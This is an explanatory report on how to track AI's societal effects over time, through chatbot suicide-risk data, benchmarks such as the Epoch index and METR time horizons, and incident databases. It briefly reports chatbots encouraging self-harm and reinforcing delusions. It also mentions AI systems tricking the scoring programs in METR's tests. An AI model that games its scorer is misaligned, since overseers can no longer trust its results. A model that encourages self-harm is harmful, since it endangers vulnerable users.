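# Tracking the societal effects of AI over time: benchmarks, incident databases, forecasts and surveys

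## What long-run monitoring of AI has to measure

Long-run monitoring of AI means measuring how AI systems affect people and society, using the same method year after year. Employers, regulators, health services and AI companies want such measurements because many of the effects that matter to them, on jobs, schooling or mental health, take years to appear. Plenty of data exists, but no single public source combines it. Researchers publish test scores for new models, several organisations keep databases of AI accidents, forecasters predict when future developments will happen, companies announce user numbers, and statistical offices count deaths, jobs and hospital visits as they did before AI existed.

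Suppose a health service wants to know whether chatbots are becoming more or less dangerous to people in distress. The test results look encouraging. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright, though most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note.

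Those users were simulated. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides a much-used figure for real users, reporting that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee multiplied that share by 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. By then OpenAI had announced 1 billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported. Applying the same 0.15% to that total gives 1.5 million, so the extra 150,000 people come entirely from the newer user count.

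News coverage and official statistics also differ in what they show. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 news articles covering 36 separate cases. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports almost no change in the number of suicides, from 48,824 in 2024 to a provisional 48,789 in 2025. Its tables classify deaths by medical cause, so they cannot show how many of these people had confided in a chatbot.

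Part of the trouble is that the question is too loose. A monitoring question has to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. A tighter version would be, "Of every 10,000 US adults who tell a chatbot that they intend to end their life, how many reach an emergency department after a suicide attempt within 30 days, in each year from 2025?" Answering it would take chat logs and hospital records for the same people. Even then, the rate alone would not show how much risk the chatbot adds or removes, because people who confide suicidal plans were already at high risk before the chat. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar people who had not used a chatbot.

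### The chain from capability to lasting change

Several causal steps separate an AI system's test scores from death rates. The system's capabilities affect how widely people use it, use creates exposure, exposure harms or benefits some people, and enough of these effects over enough years change how a society works.

| Link | In the chatbot case | Public sources that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model recognise a crisis and point to help? | Benchmarks and independent tests |
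| Use | How many people talk to chatbots? | Company announcements, surveys of people and firms |
| Exposure | How many conversations involve someone in distress? | Occasional company disclosures, surveys |
| Harm or benefit | Who comes to harm, and who gets help? | Incident databases, court filings, hospital and death records, surveys |
| Lasting change | Do people still turn to friends, doctors and helplines? | Official statistics and surveys that run for many years |

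Forecasts are missing from the table because they observe nothing. They estimate what the later links will look like before anyone can measure them.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed rule, that shows what an AI system can do under test conditions. *DistressBench* (2026), for example, contains 718 crisis conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors, with criteria for recognising the crisis and naming the right service or safety step. Test conditions differ from everyday use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that the mental-health benchmarks of 2025 tested models through an API, the interface programmers use. Companion apps add their own instructions to the model and often aim to keep the user talking, and those benchmarks missed both.

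Once an AI system is deployed, companies hold the best information about its use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes what different firms can observe. Firms that host models on their servers can measure traffic by sector and region, while firms that build applications can see what people use them for, such as therapy or screening job applicants. The public mostly gets totals, because users expect privacy and a breakdown by sector or purpose would reveal market opportunities to competitors.

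Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur, such as the number of conversations in which someone mentions suicide or the miles that driverless cars cover. The total number of users is a poor measure of it. Dividing the number of harmful events by exposure gives the rate of harm. If 20 people come to harm in 10 million conversations that mention suicide one year and 30 in 30 million the next, the count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from two per million to one. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether a product has become safer, but a hospital still needs the count to plan its beds.

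People often confuse AI incidents with hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm, such as a driverless car injuring a pedestrian in a collision. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, such as the same car running a red light on an empty street. This distinction follows the definitions proposed in *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The AI Incident Database, a public archive, does not always follow it. Its list *emotionally vulnerable individuals* includes both a lawsuit over a boy's death and an external test in which chatbots on the Nomi platform reportedly encouraged suicide. Under the OECD's definitions, a test that hurt nobody would be a hazard.

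Benchmarks don't work for measuring AI's long-run effects on society. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of deploying it, and both of these from broader changes that follow from AI's role in society. It assigns benchmarks only to immediate outputs, and for the rest it suggests methods such as programme evaluation, which studies whether something works in its real setting, for example whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work.

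It is tempting to skip all this and multiply along the chain:

people harmed ≈ users × share in distress × chance of a bad response × chance that a bad response does harm

The formula helps show how the links interact. If developers halve the chance of a bad response while the number of distressed users triples, the number of bad responses still rises by half. But the formula is hard to fill in with published figures. OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.5 million users would give a meaningless figure of 135,000 people a week, because OpenAI picks hard cases for this test and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The last factor is even harder to estimate, because someone would have to follow people after the conversation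 ended. The formula also has no term for people whom a good response helped.

### Indicators and what they stand for

Few links can be observed directly, so monitoring relies on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of those that are hidden. Emergency department visits, for example, are a rough proxy for suicide attempts. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, found a monthly average of 13,857 such visits in 2024 at the US facilities they covered, or about 166,000 over the year. An estimated 2.9 million people aged 12 or over reported attempting suicide that year. Hospitals missing from the data explain only a little of the difference, and many people who attempt suicide never go to a hospital. The proxy can still show a trend if the share of people who seek care stays roughly constant.

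An indicator's timing matters as much as its closeness to the effect being measured. A leading indicator is expected to change before the effect does. For example, a model's score on a crisis test might change before harm to users does. A lagging indicator, such as the number of registered suicides, changes only after the effect has occurred. Publication adds further delay. Final US mortality figures typically appear 11 months after the end of the year, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the effect. Emergency visits for suicide attempts lag behind the distress that caused them but may lead a change in deaths.

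An objective indicator is a figure taken from events, transactions or test results by a stated rule, such as the number of death certificates that list suicide as the cause. A subjective indicator comes from people's reports of their own experiences, opinions or expectations. For example, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

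Measures of fact and measures of opinion overlap. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so a test score based on such ratings reflects a good deal of opinion. Death certificates also involve judgement. *Mortality Data Quality*, a study of US violent deaths from 2004 to 2022, starts from the problem that a classification of "undetermined intent" may reflect how investigators documented a death as well as real doubt about it. Surveys, on the other hand, can ask about something close to plain fact, such as whether the respondent used a chatbot yesterday. Asking how much judgement went into a figure, and whose, is therefore more useful than classifying the figure as fact or opinion.

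### What a series needs if it is to last

To compare one year with another, a data series needs a stable definition, known coverage, a denominator, a revision policy and an owner likely to keep it going. The emergency department series meets most of these requirements and is a fair standard for judging AI data.

Singichetti and colleagues used one validated definition of a suspected suicide attempt throughout 2021–2025. AI incident records have no comparably settled standard, so a yearly or national count would depend on the database. The AI Incident Database's *chatgpt users experiencing suicidal ideation* dates one case to 2 July 2025, the day a Montreal web developer died. The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) dates the same case to June 2026, when the lawsuit became news, and places it in San Francisco. The unit of counting would also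 depend on the database. The OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) is a single entry covering nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users.

Definitions can also change when the software that applies them is updated. Imagine a detector that scans a million users, 1,000 of whom are in crisis. It correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so the company reports that 0.19% of users are in crisis. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the reported share drops to 0.14%, even though the same number of people are in crisis. OpenAI warns that its tools will evolve and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

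Coverage means knowing which places and people a series includes, and whether that changes. Of the 5,398 facilities that sent data, Singichetti and colleagues kept only the 3,184 that had reported consistently for the whole period. Otherwise, new hospitals joining the system would have looked like a rise in suicide attempts. According to a National Academies slide deck, the US register of violent deaths has a similar problem, because states joined it at different times and its variables have changed.

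The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. Average monthly visits for suspected attempts rose slightly, from 13,668 in 2021 to 13,889 in 2025, but total visits rose faster, so the share fell from 16.6 to 15.5 per 10,000 visits. Press reports of chatbot harm have no denominator, and Chung and colleagues state that their percentages describe the reporting and cannot give a rate among users.

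Denominators change too, which is one reason to want a revision policy, meaning a public rule for what the owner corrects, when, and whether it recalculates earlier years. Ahmad and colleagues report that the recorded death rate of multiracial Americans fell from 333.9 to 187.3 per 100,000 between 2024 and 2025, while the number of deaths in the group rose from 16,782 to 17,082. Much of that fall probably comes from a new method of estimating the population. The paper attaches a caution to the figure, without which readers could mistake the fall for a large improvement in public health.

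Long-run monitoring also depends on organizations continuing to publish data. When NPR wrote about chatbots and suicide in August 2026, it still relied on a figure that OpenAI had released the previous October. A legal requirement to publish is more dependable than voluntary disclosure. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data on its website, according to a California Assembly summary. But the law limits the reports to the items it lists, which do not include the number of users. If referrals double, readers will not know whether more people are in crisis, more people are using the product, or the software has become better at detecting crises.

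### Harms that never become events

Monitoring is easier for harms such as a crash, a data leak or a death, which have a date and usually a victim, so somebody can record them. Even then, the AI system's role may stay hidden. In a case NPR described, a 29-year-old woman's family learned of her months of conversations with ChatGPT only after her death, when a friend asked to see her laptop.

Slow harms may never produce a distinct event to record. When a person comes to depend on a chatbot for company, or a professional gradually loses a skill because software now does the work, nothing has happened that a journalist would report or a court would hear. The OECD definition of an incident is broad enough to include such harms in principle, since it covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm, but the OECD's monitor draws on public sources, which tend to leave out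 harms that don't make a story. Slow benefits, such as averted suicide attempts, go unrecorded for the same reason.

Detecting slow change requires measuring the same people, or comparable samples, repeatedly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a longitudinal study, which followed the same participants over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. A single survey would have shown only that they were correlated, and a reader might well have guessed that the dependence came first. Measuring changes in skills requires a similar design, with people tested at intervals without the software. Such studies also need a baseline from before the technology spread, which researchers can't collect afterward.

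### Where to look first

There are four views on what an organisation should watch first. Some people favour capability benchmarks, because a system's abilities show up in tests before they have effects in the world. Others favour recorded incidents, because these concern harm that has reached actual people. Supporters of forecasting argue that decisions cannot wait for such evidence, and that explicit predictions should fill the gap. A fourth group would start with usage records and official statistics, arguing that only these show how many people a change affects. The four groups disagree about whether incident counts rise and fall with actual harm, whether test scores and forecasts predict what later happens, and how far to trust people's own accounts when measured records differ.

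## The view that capability benchmarks give the earliest warning

The argument for watching benchmarks first is that AI systems gain abilities before those abilities affect society. Employers can hand a programmer's work to an AI system only once the system can do it, and a test can detect that ability within weeks of a model's release. Effects on hiring come later and take longer to show up in statistics. The main public series come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, and METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own.

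Some people compare METR's chart of AI progress to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that alerted governments to climate change before most of its effects had arrived. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) trace the comparison to the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt but caution that METR's chart plots statistical estimates rather than a physical quantity like carbon dioxide. These estimates depend on the choice of tasks and on the curve that METR fits to the results.

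Researchers can repeat a test exactly, and can run a new test on an old model if the developer still offers it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the results of earlier models. A statistical office, by contrast, can't go back and ask people in 2022 a question it thought of in 2026.

The data are also unusually open. Epoch AI publishes its code, and METR publishes its code and raw results, so outsiders can redo the calculations. However, METR keeps some of its tasks private.

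In November 2026 a capability index gave the kind of alarm that supporters of this view have in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Productivity statistics would have taken far longer to show such a change. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

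### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A recent example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

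If an education ministry had picked Tier 4 in July 2025 as its ten-year measure of what AI can do in mathematics, the scores on its chart would have risen sharply and then stayed just below 100%, however much later models improved. A reader in 2030 could mistake the flat line for a halt in progress. The ministry could switch to a harder test, but if the next model scored 8% on it, nobody could say how that compares with 97.6% on the old one.

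Hard tests also fail to distinguish between weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Any one benchmark covers a limited range of ability. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a ten-year record would need at least four in succession and some way to link their scores.

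### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite index, meaning a single number made by combining several series. Researchers from Epoch and Google DeepMind, which funded the work, set out the method in the paper by Ho and colleagues. It rests on one formula:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope is how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. A benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard has a steep slope and saturates quickly, while a wider range of difficulty makes the slope gentler and keeps the benchmark useful for longer.

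Researchers can observe only the scores, so a computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. It starts with the same default values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so nothing in the method forces the index to rise over time.

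The joining depends on models that took more than one test. Here is a small example with invented scores:

| Invented scores | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 25% |
| Model C | not tested | 75% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both slopes equal 1. Running the formula backwards turns each score into a distance:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

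Model A scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is level with that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scored 90% on the easy benchmark and 25% on the hard one, so it is 2.2 units above the first and 1.1 units below the second. The hard benchmark is therefore 3.3 units harder than the easy one. Model C scored 75% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1.1 units above that benchmark and 4.4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

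These units are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius. If Model A is set to 130 and Model C to 150, the 4.4 units between them equal 20 points, Model B is at 140 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 145. Epoch sets the scale of the real index in the same way, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) at 130 and GPT-5 (at medium reasoning) at 150.

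The invented example also shows the effect of saturation. If we add a Model D at 160 points, the formula predicts scores on the easy benchmark of 98.8% for C and 99.9% for D, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. On the hard benchmark it predicts 75% and 96%, so the index can still separate the two models if somebody runs the harder test.

Epoch's published data contain real chains of this kind. LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, scored 11% on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics. GPT-5 scored 87% on a much harder mock olympiad exam. GPT-4 has scores on both, 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the olympiad exam, so it helps connect the two tests. The resulting values are about 96 for LLaMA-7B, 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5.

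A bridge between benchmarks can also spread errors. If Model B's developer had trained it specifically for the easy test, B would look too capable, which would make the hard benchmark look too difficult and C look too capable as well. Real estimates rely on many bridges, and Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for every model. It also runs its own tests, because developers may report only their flattering scores. Epoch acknowledges that developers can still optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. If so, the ECI would understate how far these models trail proprietary ones.

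A single score also can't show where a model's abilities are uneven. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch now publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, which help organisations that care about one kind of work. None of them covers how a model responds to a person in crisis, so a health service worried about chatbots would still need a specialised test such as DistressBench.

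Small differences in the index deserve little attention. In Epoch's published table, GPT-5 has an ECI of 149.63 on its high reasoning setting and 150 on medium, even though the high setting did better on both mathematics benchmarks listed for the two settings. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's value may change without anyone retesting it. This keeps the series consistent, but anyone who quotes a value should keep a dated copy of the data.

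Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When almost every model fails a test, the scores give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty in such cases. This matters for early warning because the rankings of the most capable models depend most on these new benchmarks.

### How METR turns test results into hours

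A manager or minister would not recognise what ten points on the ECI represent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's alternative, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR starts by timing people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

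The AI system then attempts each task, normally six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Staff check suspicious runs in case the system has tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's human time. In symbols, with p for the chance of success and t for the human time:

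ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

The value of *a* reflects how capable the system is, and *b* reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

A hypothetical system succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. Its odds are two to one (67%) on one-hour tasks and four to one (80%) on 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who needs reliable work.

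The two horizons should not count as separate evidence, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a system can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving at the long tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though people often misread it as the time the system spends working. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times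 come from people who were new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

The time horizon is closely related to the ECI, although the two are measured differently. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among models with both measurements. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check.

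### A ruler that is too short

A time horizon measured in hours has no maximum, unlike a percentage score, but the tasks used to estimate it can become too easy to measure further progress. According to a February progress report by METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January expansion increased the total from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

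In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to more than a working week. Cotra also notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses, which adds to the noise.

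Small technical choices now matter more too. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last point on the old version of the chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

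METR published a replacement task suite in November 2026. In the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

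In the earlier chart, the horizon doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. Some readings of the data since 2024 give growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Over two years, that small difference in doubling time would produce a 100-fold increase instead of a 64-fold one.

Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful outputs, may be part of the reason. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks with automatic scoring therefore cover the work that this training improves fastest, and are likely to overstate progress on other kinds of work.

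Adding judgment tasks corrects some of that bias, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed their addition. But it makes the series more expensive and, since people have to judge the results, less objective. Very long tasks are also impractical to time, because METR would have to pay several skilled people for weeks or months to measure how long a single task takes. If it estimates those times instead, the unit that made the chart easy to understand will depend partly on opinion.

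### What the reanalyses change

METR publishes its data, so outside statisticians have been able to test the method in detail. Their main concern is construct validity, or how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A time horizon is a good measure of capability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which they fitted to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, it was close to a straight line.

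A system can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest gain in ability. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The correction matters most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 at about 4 minutes. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they predicted results for groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The flexible curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

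None of this overturns the trend. The fitting does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also found that their direct estimates of ability nearly match METR's published horizons after rescaling, so METR's chart may be a better guide to general skill at software tasks than to the literal number of minutes on its axis.

A more serious problem is that the roughly straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty for AI may not continue beyond the longest of the 228 tasks, which take about 30 hours. Horizons could jump with little real progress if week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, or stall while systems continue to improve if difficulty rises steeply. Task length is also a less useful measure in some fields. METR itself found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding.

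The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

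If METR's testers were faster than ordinary professionals by the same factor on every task, correcting for this would change the models' horizons but not their doubling time. For example, if three successive models had horizons of one, two and four hours, and an ordinary professional needed 2.3 times as long as METR's testers, the corrected horizons would be 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours. Each would still be double the one before. The doubling time would change only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

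A stable past trend does not determine how the trend will continue. The blog post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the data. The models describe the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

METR's series is better evidence that capabilities on well-defined software tasks have grown very fast than of how long a task any given model can handle. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a system can take over a finance department's day-and-a-half jobs. The gap between the tasks METR tests and ordinary work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at the 80% threshold, horizons inferred from ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research work. Tests built from real freelance projects, such as the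 Remote Labor Index, are closer to ordinary work, but whether any of these scores predict effects on jobs is a separate question.

Organisations that want to track AI capability need only a few data series. Those that already use Epoch AI's data can find METR's results there too, on the page *METR Time Horizons*. That page loosely describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, so it is better to quote METR's own definition.

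| Series | Owner | Unit | How it handles saturation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Share of problems solved | Harder tiers and revised problem sets | One subject, and Tier 4 is already saturated |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 medium at 150 | Links old and new benchmarks through models that took both | One number for uneven abilities, and past values can shift |
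| Indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity | Epoch AI | Points, scaled to match the general index | Links benchmarks within one field | Fewer benchmarks, so some models have no value |
| 50% time horizon | METR | Human working time | Adds longer tasks | Mostly software, with few very long tasks and uncertain human times |
| 80% time horizon | METR | Human working time | Adds longer tasks | Comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it adds little independent evidence |

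## The view that recorded incidents are the evidence that counts

The people who run incident databases want monitoring to start from harm that has already happened. A benchmark covers the failures its designers thought of, but AI systems in use also fail in ways that nobody tested for. One recognition system, for example, read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept making the same mistakes and had no shared record of them.

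McGregor's model is aviation, an industry that studies and archives its accidents so that other airlines and manufacturers can avoid them. According to the AI Incident Database, decades of improvements to safety systems and training have cut aviation deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harmful drug reactions, which can reveal side effects too rare to show up in a trial. Publicizing safety records may help too. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

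In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that careful companies would also gain from good records, because without government safety statistics people will blame them for harm done by the sector's least responsible firm.

A single detailed report can show engineers how to prevent a repeat, even if a hundred similar failures went unreported. But to know whether flying is getting safer, an analyst needs a record of nearly every crash and the number of miles flown. AI incident databases mostly lack both a near-complete record of failures and a measure of how much AI is used, so the comparison with aviation is a better argument for learning from individual entries than for counting them to measure trends.

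### How an event becomes an entry

Counting incidents is harder still without an agreed definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, which the OECD counts separately as hazards. Sidhu and colleagues also note that no database has settled whether one model harming many people in the same way counts as one incident or many.

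Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors accept or reject it under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of cases come up. They group reports of the same event, including later lawsuits, under one incident number. Most reports are news articles, but in November 2026 the database added a notice from the Japanese city of Toyooka, whose autonomous bus had hit a stone wall on its first day of service without injuring anyone.

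The editors also search for cases themselves. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then working backwards through local news to find earlier ones. This produced a large cluster of entries from a small country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, uses the database as its main source on incidents because its records are reliable and stable. It also notes that manual review is slower and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

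The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way, with public submissions and human curation. Its scope is wider, including ordinary algorithms and automation, and events that could have caused harm but did not. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 separate incidents since 2016 in this repository and the AI Incident Database combined, as of early September 2026. The AI Incident Database had still only reached incident number 1828 in mid-November, so the AIAAIC Repository must hold at least 1,000 incidents that the other database lacks.

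The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects its cases automatically. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups with AI-related tags, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A small model removes the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most articles get a different label from the event, the event takes that label. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

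The OECD's incident monitor runs every day and covers news from the previous four days. The OECD warns that later articles about the same incident are likely to become a separate entry, so a case that returns to the news when it reaches court may appear in the monitor twice.

The hazard category is very broad. The hazards that the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed on 5 and 6 December 2026 included two warnings from the head of MI6, a technology investor's warning about human extinction, and a fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up to protect encryption. The labels can also be wrong. The monitor classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, but bank staff and police had stopped it before the target lost any money, so it would be a hazard under the OECD's definition. Counting harm would require at least filtering out the hazards and reading a sample of what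 remains.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and other categories. Readers can then plot, for example, only the incidents that caused severe harm. The reliability of such a chart depends on the labels. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers.

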